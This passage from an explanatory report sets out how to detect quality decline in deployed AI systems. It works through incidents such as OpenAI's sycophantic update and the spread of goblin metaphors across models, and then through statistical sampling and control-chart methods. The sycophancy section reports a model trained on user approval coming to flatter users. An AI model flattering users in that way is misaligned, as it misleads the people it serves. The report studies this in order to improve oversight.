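Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations on the model, had experts try it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users. The evaluation results generally looked good, and the users in the test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because the test users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

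The A/B test was not an independent check on the training, because user ratings helped shape the update and were also among the measures OpenAI used to judge it. If people tend to approve of flattery, both the training and the test will favour a flattering model. The company in the running example would have the same problem if it flagged replies by predicting which ones would annoy the customer, because that rule would not flag the returns mistake.

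OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The problem was probably caught quickly in part because the change reached everyone within two days, so there was a single recent event to blame. Anthropic's faults each reached only some users, at different times.

### Complaints with no single cause

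In autumn 2025, a growing number of people complained publicly that Codex was getting worse. The team saw no sign of this in its own use or its main product metrics, but it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found a handful of small problems instead of one big one.

Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A growing share of sessions also used compaction, in which Codex summarises a conversation that has almost filled the model's context window and starts afresh from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that results were worse in sessions with more compactions.

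To find the weak hardware, the engineers trained models to predict whether users would keep coming back, using details of each request such as the software version and the machine that handled it. They also ran separate evaluations on each type of hardware. An average over all the machines could easily have hidden the difference.

In another OpenAI incident, in May 2026, users reported that GPT-5.5 was performing worse. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of the company's status log, shows that a fix was in place about eight hours after OpenAI announced an investigation. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes the head of Codex as saying that the team had fixed two issues from the previous 48 hours or so, and adds that no formal postmortem followed. The Chinese company Zhipu has also published an account of trouble with its GLM-5 models. According to openclaweco's *Zhipu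 AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users doing complex coding tasks had reported garbled and repetitive output. The reports of both incidents are second-hand and give little detail about causes.

### Steps that look like a slope

Most of the faults so far began on a particular day but looked gradual because they overlapped. Anthropic says the combined effect of the 2026 changes resembled broad, inconsistent degradation.

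Five separate faults, arriving about five weeks apart, could have caused the decline in the running example. Suppose each affects 2% of replies, or 1,000 a week, and spoils one in ten of them, adding 100 missed errors a week. After 26 weeks, the weekly total has risen from 200 to 700. Someone who checked it only every couple of months would see what looked like a steady decline. The distinction matters for the repair because, unlike a slow drift in what customers ask about, each fault has a start date and a change that someone can undo.

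OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's successive models used more and more metaphors about goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the word "goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses than before. No evaluation score had dropped, and the increase did not seem especially alarming.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins had grown again by GPT-5.4, and this time investigators broke down the traffic by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. A reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured creature metaphors in training. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many examples in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5. That model had started training before anyone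 found the cause, and its goblin rate was even higher.

Goblins do little harm, but the same mechanism could pass on a harmful habit. This is a real case of a system's own outputs, flaws included, becoming training examples for its successor.

### Models that declined without being changed

The best evidence of slow drift in the strict sense comes from medicine, where hospitals may run the same prediction model for years and eventually learn what happened to each patient. These models produce risk scores instead of text, so their rates of decline do not apply directly to a system that writes replies.

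In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four such systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models, their inputs or their thresholds. Kopanitsa measured discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. It is measured by the AUROC, which is the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. If a system is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme.

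Each cell in the table gives the figure from testing before launch, then the first six months of use, then the period after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

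In the first two systems, calibration had worsened noticeably within six months, while the ranking had barely changed. A team that watched only the AUROC would have noticed the decline late. Under a flagging rule with a fixed cut-off, such as "flag everything with a risk above 20%", poor calibration changes which cases get flagged even if their order is still right.

The decline was associated more with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients, though Kopanitsa does not claim that either caused it. Staff could have seen the missing data at once, whereas confirmed outcomes took one to three days for the ward system and two to eight weeks for the outpatient one. The study has one author and covers one organisation. Part of the first drop may be because the tests before launch were too favourable, but this can't explain why all four systems kept declining after six months.

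*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports a similar pattern over a longer period, though for a model that was not in use. Researchers froze the model, which predicted severe tooth loss, in 2016 and tested it on later rounds of an American health survey. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but it was predicting about 27% more cases than there were.

A much larger study shows that overall accuracy can hold steady while a system's warnings become less reliable. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients for their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores from 2016 to 2020 with what happened to the patients. Among those in the top tenth for risk, the share who went into hospital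 or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. Overall accuracy was almost exactly the same in 2016 and 2020, at 89.9%.

The number of high-risk patients hardly changed either, because high-risk was defined as the top tenth of patients. One of the agency's quality measures, the share of high-risk patients who received palliative care, stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. Over the same period, false alarms rose from 61% to 69% of the patients who received that care.

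The most pronounced changes came with the COVID-19 pandemic, and Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. Hospital stays and deaths within 90 days fell from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. The algorithm put about 48% of the patients who had either outcome in its top tenth both at the start and at the end, so the drop in these outcomes accounts for nearly all of the extra false alarms. Fewer cases were missed in the unflagged group, so that group got slightly better while the flagged group got worse. This differs from the running example, where the flagged replies look the same and the approved ones get worse.

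### What the companies changed

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised continuous evaluations on live systems, and tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy. The Claude Code decline began about six months later. This doesn't prove that the measures failed, because the 2026 changes were in the product built around the model and didn't affect Anthropic's direct service to developers.

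In 2026 Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact version the public gets, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce quality would get longer trial periods and a gradual rollout. The company also set out to improve its automated code reviewer and give it more of the surrounding code.

OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to hold back a model, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. It also added sycophancy to its launch evaluations, planned an opt-in early trial for users, and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations.

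The Codex team had all of OpenAI's employees use the same setup as outside customers, months before Anthropic took a similar step. Tibo reports that the team also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off for some users), so that fewer versions ran at once. Codex's new feedback command lets engineers trace a bad conversation to the machine that handled it, and a permanent team now monitors how Codex performs in everyday use.

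The companies wrote these lists within days or weeks of each incident, too early to know whether the measures would work. None of the lists includes having people regularly read a random sample of ordinary outputs.

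## How does a random sample of approved outputs reveal missed errors?

Someone who reads a random sample of a few hundred approved replies can estimate how many of the 49,000 contain an error. The flagged replies cannot be used for this estimate because they contain no missed errors.

Choosing the sample at random matters as much as reading it carefully. Suppose a reviewer reads 733 of 49,000 approved replies and finds 3 errors. That alone proves only that between 3 and 48,270 replies are wrong, since the 48,267 unread ones could all be correct or all be faulty. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such limits from a confidence interval, which also depends on how the checker picked the items. If software drew the 733 at random and half of all replies were wrong, the reviewer would have found about 366 errors, so finding 3 practically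 rules that out. This reasoning fails if the 733 were Monday morning's replies or the ones a supervisor happened to open.

Software can number every approved reply in the log and draw a sample at random. The log has to be complete, and the reader has to judge every reply drawn. A reader who swaps a confusing reply for the next one on the list may be removing the replies most likely to contain errors.

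### How many replies does it take to find an error?

Let p be the missed-error rate and n the number of replies in the sample. A randomly drawn reply is correct with probability 1 − p, and all n are correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

This treats the draws as independent. They aren't quite, because nobody reads the same reply twice, but with 49,000 replies the difference is negligible.

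For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the sample size n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where p is the share of approved replies that contain an error. At the start, when p is 200/49,000, the sample needs 733 replies. At week 26, when p is 700/49,000, it needs 209.

| Replies read | Reading time | Chance of finding an error at the start | Chance at week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 hours | 18% | 51% |
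| 100 | 3.3 hours | 34% | 76% |
| 209 | 7 hours | 57% | 95% |
| 400 | 13 hours | 81% | 99.7% |
| 733 | 24 hours | 95% | over 99.9% |

A sample with no errors also sets an upper limit on the missed-error rate. At 95% confidence, the limit for a random sample of n outputs is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If a sample of 300 replies contains no errors, the missed-error rate is probably below 1%. Technologists found no mistakes in the 151 thyroid results they rechecked, which gives a limit of about 2%.

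Drug-safety specialists use the rule of three when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. If none of 1,500 patients has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

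The rule assumes that the reviewer decided on one sample in advance. At week 26, a sample of 209 replies has about a one in twenty chance of showing no errors. A manager who keeps drawing new samples until one shows no errors, up to five in total, has a 23% chance of getting one even if nobody fixes anything. Lawyers who use software to search for documents face the same problem. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common routine in which a team tests a sample of the leftover documents, does more work if the test fails, and tests again until it passes. Repeated testing makes the team more likely to stop when a lucky sample makes the results look better than they are.

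### From finding errors to estimating the rate

One error in the sample shows that missed errors exist, which most people would already have assumed. It doesn't show that the error rate has risen, because a sample of 209 has a 57% chance of containing at least one error even at the starting rate. To detect a rise, the reviewer has to estimate the current rate.

Three errors in 733 replies give an estimated error rate of 0.41%, or about 200 missed errors a week. The usual textbook margin, ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would put the true rate between −0.05% and 0.87%. A negative error rate is impossible, and the formula is unreliable whenever the error count is this small.

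The Wilson interval avoids the problem. With p̂ as the rate in the sample and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 errors in 733, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.14% to 1.20%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the error rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing 3 or fewer errors, and its lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing 3 or more. For the same sample, the exact interval runs from 0.08% to 1.19%, or about 40 to 580 missed errors a week. Either method will do if the organisation uses it consistently.

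At week 26, a sample of the same size would contain about 10 errors, giving an exact interval of 0.66% to 2.5%, which overlaps the earlier interval. Even if the error rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between 3 and 10 errors about one time in eleven.

Narrower intervals are expensive. To estimate a rate near p to within a margin d takes roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

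replies. Estimating the starting rate of 0.41% to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 3,900 replies, or 130 hours of reading.

However, the reader also sees what the errors are. About 7 of the 10 errors at week 26 would be replies that promise 30 days for returns. A reader who knows the new policy should be alerted by seven instances of a mistake that has never appeared in the flagged queue, even while the statistics leave room for doubt.

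### The elusion test

Lawyers have argued for years over this kind of sampling in large lawsuits, where each side must hand over its responsive documents, meaning those the other side has properly asked for. There may be millions of documents to search, so software picks out the likely ones and people read those. The rest form a discard pile, much like the approved replies. In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample from the pile to estimate how many responsive documents are still in it.

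In 2018 US judge Iain Johnston ordered such a test in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, a case about drug prices. The two sides had agreed to search by keyword but not on how to check the results. According to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g) in a Keyword Search* (2018), the defendants said a sample would be too burdensome but offered no evidence. The order required a margin of two percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents in the worst case of p = 0.5. That margin would be useless for the customer replies, because their missed-error rate starts at 0.4%.

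Lilith Bat-Leah works through a better way to choose the sample size in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* (technology-assisted review), published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. In the example, lawyers have found 4,000 responsive documents, have 100,000 left unread, and want to show that they found at least 75% of everything responsive. This share is called recall, or sensitivity. Since 4,000 is 75% of 5,333, they can have missed at most 1,333 documents, or 1.33% of the unread pile. If a sample of 1,078 unread documents contains no more than 7 responsive ones, the lawyers can be 95% confident that the share of responsive documents in the pile is below this limit.

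In the example, the lawyers find 3. The elusion rate is then between roughly 0.06% and 0.81%, so the pile of 100,000 probably holds between 60 and 810 responsive documents. Recall is between 4,000/4,810 and 4,000/4,060, or 83% to 99%. (The limits match the exact method, and Wilson's would be 0.09% and 0.82%.)

A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn against reading an elusion rate of 3% as a recall of 97%. Elusion is the share of the discard pile that is responsive, while recall is the share of all responsive documents that the software found. In their example, recall is only 55% at an elusion rate of 5%, because the discard pile is nine times the size of the set the software selected.

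The same conversion works for the replies. Staff find 300 errors a week in the flagged queue, and the first sample suggested that between 40 and 580 more get through, so the flagging rule's sensitivity is somewhere between 34% and 88%. The range is wide, but much narrower than the flagged replies alone allowed.

### What the elusion test leaves out

The elusion test gives a fair estimate of what is in the discard pile, but it can overstate how complete the whole review was because it assumes that people correctly judged every document they read.

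Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases, gives a made-up example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers have marked 250,000 documents as responsive and 750,000 as not responsive, and 4 million remain unread. Sampling each group gives an estimate of how many documents are really responsive.

| Group | Documents | Responsive in sample | Estimated total responsive |
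|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Marked not responsive | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

The sample of unread documents alone gives an estimated recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples lowers the estimate to 225,000/605,000, or 37%. Most of the relevant documents that the review missed were in the group that people had read and rejected.

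The gap can be large in real cases too. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes how ten barristers searched 169,000 documents from Irish litigation over a failed insurer. For five requests, recall estimated from the elusion test was 16 to 36 percentage points higher than recall estimated from a blind check of samples from every group. For a sixth, it was 14 points lower. Part of the difference arose because the original reviewers also judged the elusion samples. But when an independent reader judged the same samples, estimated recall was still above 90% for three of the six requests, against 42% to 69% in the blind check. The study covers one lawsuit, and its co-author Gordon Cormack developed the rival tool that performed better in it.

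A June 2026 comparison by the law firm Redgrave used a collection of 45,004 documents that a team of 24 people had searched with software that learned from their decisions. The sample from the discard pile contained nothing responsive, so the tool reported a recall of 100%, but a random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, explains that when a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, it dropped out of the results and the mistake also became part of the software's training. Cameron adds that the 64% reflects this team and set-up, not the method in general.

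The proposed remedy is to sample every group and hide from the reader which group each document came from. A 2018 court order in a price-fixing case over chickens set the pattern, using the same three sample sizes as Forrest's example. Judges in the Uber and insulin-price cases have since rejected plans to rely on an elusion sample alone. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the software company Relativity, usually prefer one random sample from the whole collection, which readers also judge blind.

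For the customer replies, this means sampling the approved replies as well as the flagged ones, both those that staff corrected and those they cleared. Staff may be clearing replies that contain real errors, and people who read the sample can miss errors too. What staff do with the flagged replies affects how many errors the whole arrangement catches, but not the missed-error rate for the 49,000 approved replies.

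### Reading more where errors are likely

Reviewers who check a simple random sample of the approved replies spend most of their time on correct ones. If they know where errors tend to occur, they can instead divide the replies into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each.

Suppose one in ten approved replies at week 26 is about returns or refunds, and that this group contains all 500 new errors and 20 of the 200 older ones.

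| | Returns and refunds | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Approved replies | 4,900 | 44,100 |
| Missed errors | 520 | 180 |
| Missed-error rate | 10.6% | 0.41% |
| Proportional sample of 733 | 73 | 660 |
| Neyman sample of 733 | 256 | 477 |
| Errors expected in the Neyman sample | 27 | 2 |
| Replies that each sampled reply stands for | 19.1 | 92.5 |

The proportional sample gives each group its share of the reading. The other division follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the sample from each group should be proportional to

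N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the group's size and p its error rate. The square root measures how much the replies in a group differ from one another. If nearly all of them are correct, reading more of them adds little.

The Neyman sample would contain about 29 errors, against 10 in a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing 29 by 733 gives 4%, nearly three times the true rate, because the sample contains far too many replies about returns. To correct for this, the reviewer weights each error by the inverse of its chance of selection. The chance was 256 in 4,900 for a reply about returns, so each one stands for 19.1 replies, and each of the others stands for 92.5. The estimate is then

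27 × 19.1 + 2 × 92.5 ≈ 700 missed errors

which is correct. A simple random sample would need about 1,330 replies to be equally precise.

The rule needs the error rates, which the reviewer is trying to find out, but the reviewer can use rates from an earlier sample instead. Out-of-date rates make the result less precise, but they don't bias it as long as every group gets a random sample and the right weight. At the start of the example, the error rate was 0.41% in both groups, so the rule would have split the sample in proportion to group size, with 73 replies about returns.

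How much Neyman's rule helps depends on the case. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers to exam questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated checks of 200 answers. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks and 2.46 when checks were proportional to group size. Neyman's rule reduced it only to 2.41, even with the true rates supplied. The model's confidence was a poor guide to whether an individual answer was right, but this did not harm the estimates because the researchers used confidence only to form the groups.

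*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports larger savings from a method that updates its estimates as it goes along. The median number of checks needed to reach a margin of two percentage points fell from 814 to 603 on one dataset, from 980 to 790 on another and from 1,539 to 1,394 on a third. By default, the method gives 70% of the weight to Neyman's rule and 30% to simple random sampling. The random share helps prevent wrong early estimates from sending nearly all the checks to one group.

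### Scores as a guide to sampling

The same idea works without separate groups. Every day, Pinterest measures the share of views on its site that go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company gives each item a chance of selection that rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking item some chance of selection. The estimate then divides each sampled item's contribution by that item's chance of selection.

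The risk score determines only how likely an item is to enter the sample. A language model separately assesses whether the item breaks the rules. If the score gets worse over time, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, so a company could use its flagging model's score this way without assuming the model is right. Dobi and colleagues also found that their measure was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, which is a further reason not to rely on complaints.

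Targeting can go too far. Suppose the reviewer reads 689 replies about returns and only 44 of the others. Each of the 44 now stands for about 1,000 replies, so a single error among them adds 1,000 to the estimate. Pinterest watches for this with a measure devised by the statistician Leslie Kish, the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 54, so the 733 replies estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 54 drawn at random. This measure is only a rough guide, because it includes the precision lost through unequal weights but not the precision gained by sampling more where the errors are. It gives 576 for the Neyman sample, although that sample estimates the rate as precisely as 1,330 replies drawn at random.

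A reviewer who reads only replies about returns will find the most errors, about 78 in 733 replies. But those replies provide no information about the other 44,100, and weighting can't correct for leaving those out of the selection entirely. Reading only replies about returns may still be the best use of the reviewer's time if the goal is to find and correct as many errors as possible.

### Cervical smears and job adverts

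Like an approved AI output, a cervical smear that a screener passes as normal usually gets no second look, so laboratories reread some of these smears to find missed disease. In *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method*, Mulligan, de las Morenas and colleagues (1998) compared two ways of choosing which to reread, using smears from 11 clinical sources with very different levels of disease. Rereading a random 10% of all negative smears gave a false-negative fraction of 3%, while targeting the sources where more than 20% of smears were abnormal gave 5.9%.

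Targeting roughly doubled the yield, but the 5.9% describes patients at higher risk and would be misleading as a figure for the whole laboratory. The laboratory reread every negative smear from the high-risk sources and 5% of those from the others. If it drew that 5% at random, it could also have estimated an overall figure by counting each missed case in the 5% sample as 20.

Checking only flagged items can leave the cases a model missed undetected. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a small language model read 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts and flag the fully remote jobs, to compare their pay with that of other jobs. The flags were about 95% correct, so a check of flagged adverts would have found few errors. But the model missed 55% of the adverts that employers had marked as remote. With the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable ones.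 After an audit of both flagged and unflagged adverts, the figure was about 15%.

Nearly all of the bias came from the misses. When Farahat removed the model's misses, using the employers' own markings as the truth, the bias disappeared. Removing the false alarms left it in place. About two-thirds of the bias came from which adverts the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. The model tended to catch short adverts that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. The long adverts were for better-paid jobs. In the customer replies, too, the errors that the rule catches can't be used to judge how much harm the missed ones do.

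About 28,500 of the adverts in the audit had no flag and no keyword that suggested remote work. None of those checked in the first rounds was remote, but the true rate could still have been as high as 3.3%, enough to change the results. Neyman's rule would have stopped the reading too early, since it assigns no further sample to a group with no known errors. Farahat therefore replaced the group's estimated rate of zero with the upper limit from the rule of three, and read more. After 336 adverts without a remote job, that limit was below 0.9%.

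The single-author paper covers one dataset and one model. Farahat also shows that false alarms can cause most of the bias if the misses are random and the category is rare. But only a sample of unflagged items can show whether this is the case.

### When errors come in batches

Errors with a common cause tend to occur together, as when Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025 gave some users many bad answers and others none. A simple random sample of individual replies still gives a valid interval for the week, even if all 700 errors have the same cause. This clustering becomes a problem when a reviewer reads replies in groups, such as whole conversations or an hour of the log, which is quicker and provides context.

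Suppose the reviewer reads m replies from each group. Let σ² be the variance of a single reply, scored as 1 if it contains an error and 0 if not, and let ρ be the correlation between two replies in the same group. If ρ is 0, an error in one reply says nothing about its neighbours. If ρ is 1, the replies in a group are either all right or all wrong. The number of errors in a group has the variance

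mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

The first term comes from the replies themselves and the second from the pairs. Independent replies would have only the first term, so reading in groups multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. Dividing the number of replies by it gives the effective sample size.

In an extreme case, the 49,000 approved replies might come in 490 batches of 100, with all 700 errors in 7 batches where every reply is wrong. Suppose a reviewer reads 10 whole batches, or 1,000 replies. With ρ = 1 the design effect is 100, so the sample gives only as much information as 10 independent replies. The chance of finding an error is 13%, compared with over 99.9% if the 1,000 replies were drawn one at a time.

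Real correlations are usually much lower, but even a weak one makes a sample of large groups much less informative. If ρ is 0.1, those 10 whole batches give about as much information as 92 independent replies. Reading 10 replies from each of 100 batches gives as much as about 526, and reading 4 from each of 250 gives as much as about 769. A reviewer who needs context can draw single replies at random and read the conversation around each one, but count only the drawn reply.

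Errors can also cluster in time. A sample from one week gives a sound estimate for that week, but it is a much weaker guide to the next if errors mostly come from faults that begin on a particular day. Reviewing 100 replies in each of 52 weeks takes as much work as reviewing a single sample of 5,200, but only the weekly samples can show when a fault began.

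## How does trend review tell a slow decline from noise?

Weekly samples produce small counts that rise and fall by chance, so trend review needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when a high count or a run of fairly high counts means something has changed.

Suppose staff read 300 randomly drawn approved replies every week, which takes about 10 hours. They can expect about 1.2 errors a week at the start (300 × 200/49,000) and 4.3 by week 26. A single week's count is a poor guide to the underlying error rate. At the starting rate, about one week in eight has three or more errors, and at the week 26 rate, about one week in fourteen has one or none.

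The American physicist Walter Shewhart worked on this problem for factories in the 1920s. *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons* (2018) describes how his charts sort variation into two kinds. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter of a stable process, and special-cause variation comes from something specific that someone can look for. At the starting error rate, a manager who demands an explanation for every week with three errors will be given reasons for what is usually chance variation.

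### A limit for each week

A Shewhart chart plots each week's count against a limit, usually three standard deviations above the baseline. Counts of rare errors roughly follow the Poisson distribution. If λ errors are expected, the chance of finding exactly x is

e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!

and the standard deviation is √λ. With a baseline of 1.22, the limit is 1.22 + 3 × 1.11, or about 4.5, so a week with five or more errors gives a signal. The chance of this in any one week is 0.8% at the start and 43% at week 26.

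If the weekly count of missed errors rises by about 19 every week, the chart has an even chance of signalling by week 12 and a 93% chance by week 20. At week 12, about 430 wrong replies a week are going out unread.

The chart tests each week separately, so it doesn't combine evidence across weeks. Three consecutive weeks with four errors each would not trigger an alert, although at the starting rate the chance of getting four or more errors in each of three consecutive weeks is only about one in 20,000.

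### Adding up the weeks

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one week to the next. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that researchers in both factory quality control and machine learning use it, with formulas that look different but are equivalent. If x_t is the number of errors in week t, the score is

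S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Each week, the score rises by the number of errors and falls by an allowance k. The score can't fall below zero, so a long good spell doesn't build up credit that would hide a later decline. The chart signals when the score reaches a threshold.

The allowance depends on which change the chart should catch. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, explain that the best weight for each observation is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the observation is at the bad rate, divided by how likely it is at the acceptable one. Among charts with equally rare false alarms, this weight gives the shortest average delay. For Poisson counts with an acceptable rate λ₀ and a bad rate λ₁, the logarithm is

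x × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

Dividing by ln(λ₁/λ₀) turns this into x − k, where

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀) = 3.061 / 1.253 ≈ 2.44

Rounding k to 2.5 makes the sums easy to do by hand. A threshold of 3 is reasonable, for reasons given in the next part.

Suppose the samples in the first seven weeks contain 1, 2, 0, 1, 3, 1 and 2 errors. The score reaches 0.5 in week 5 and returns to zero in week 6. The next seven weeks go as follows.

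| Week | Errors in the sample | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, so 0 |
| 11 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.5 + 4 − 2.5 = 2.0 |
| 13 | 3 | 2.0 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 |
| 14 | 3 | 2.5 + 3 − 2.5 = 3.0, signal |

The numbers are invented, but their total of 30 is about what a steady rise would produce in 14 weeks. No week reaches five errors, so the Shewhart chart has not signalled by the time the CUSUM does.

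The last time the score was at zero shows roughly when the change happened, here week 10. If the cause is a faulty update, staff can check what changed around then. The date is misleading for a gradual decline like this one, which began in week 1.

### False alarms and delay

Any chart will eventually give a false alarm. Statisticians usually compare charts by average run length, the average number of weeks until the first signal. It should be long while the system is fine and short once the system has got worse.

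| Chart | Missed errors stay at 200 a week | Jump to 400 | Jump to 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, five or more errors | 119 weeks | 9.8 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 2.5 | 100 weeks | 7.2 weeks | 2.1 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 233 weeks | 9.4 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

The Shewhart figures are one divided by the weekly chance of a signal. The CUSUM figures take more work, and an appendix by Steiner and colleagues gives the method. With k at 2.5 and a threshold of 3, a score that hasn't yet signalled can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5. The Poisson formula gives the chance of moving from each of these values to each of the others in a week. If R is the table of those chances, I the identity matrix and **1** a column of ones, the average run lengths from each starting value are

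(I − R)^(−1) × **1**

Raising the CUSUM threshold from 2.5 to 3 more than doubles the time between false alarms but delays detection of a doubled error rate by about two weeks. At a threshold of 3, the CUSUM gives about half as many false alarms as the Shewhart chart and is just as fast. In the steady rise, it also has an even chance of signalling by week 12. The advantage is modest, and neither chart can make up for a sample that yields one or two errors a week.

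Hospitals that monitor surgery face the same trade-off between false alarms and slow detection, on a larger scale. Steiner and colleagues set a chart for deaths after heart operations to give a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or once in nine years at the hospital they studied. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would signal after 215 patients on average. A simpler score, actual deaths minus predicted deaths, would take 485 patients at the same false alarm rate.

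The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a third kind of chart. It plots

z_t = w × x_t + (1 − w) × z_(t−1)

With w at 0.2, this week's count has a weight of 20%, last week's 16%, the week before's 12.8%, and so on. The usual limit is

λ₀ + 3 × √λ₀ × √(w / (2 − w))

which comes to 2.33 errors here. In the invented series, the average passes it in week 12, two weeks before the CUSUM signals. That doesn't make it the better chart, because one series proves little and this limit assumes bell-shaped data. Small counts have a longer upper tail, so they will cross it by chance more often than the textbook figure suggests. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) prefers the EWMA on grounds of convenience, since a CUSUM has to restart after each signal. An average number of errors is also easier to explain in a meeting than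 a cumulative score.

All these figures assume that the organisation knows its baseline, but it has to estimate this from an early period. Twelve weeks of samples would contain about 15 errors, giving a 95% interval of 0.7 to 2.1 errors per week for the true rate. An estimate that is too low will cause frequent false alarms, while one that is too high will make the chart slower to detect a decline. A larger sample at the beginning, before any decline, is therefore worth the extra reading time.

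### Baselines that move

Many dashboards compare each week with the recent past, such as the average of the previous eight weeks. This is convenient because nobody has to choose a baseline, but it can hide a slow decline almost completely.

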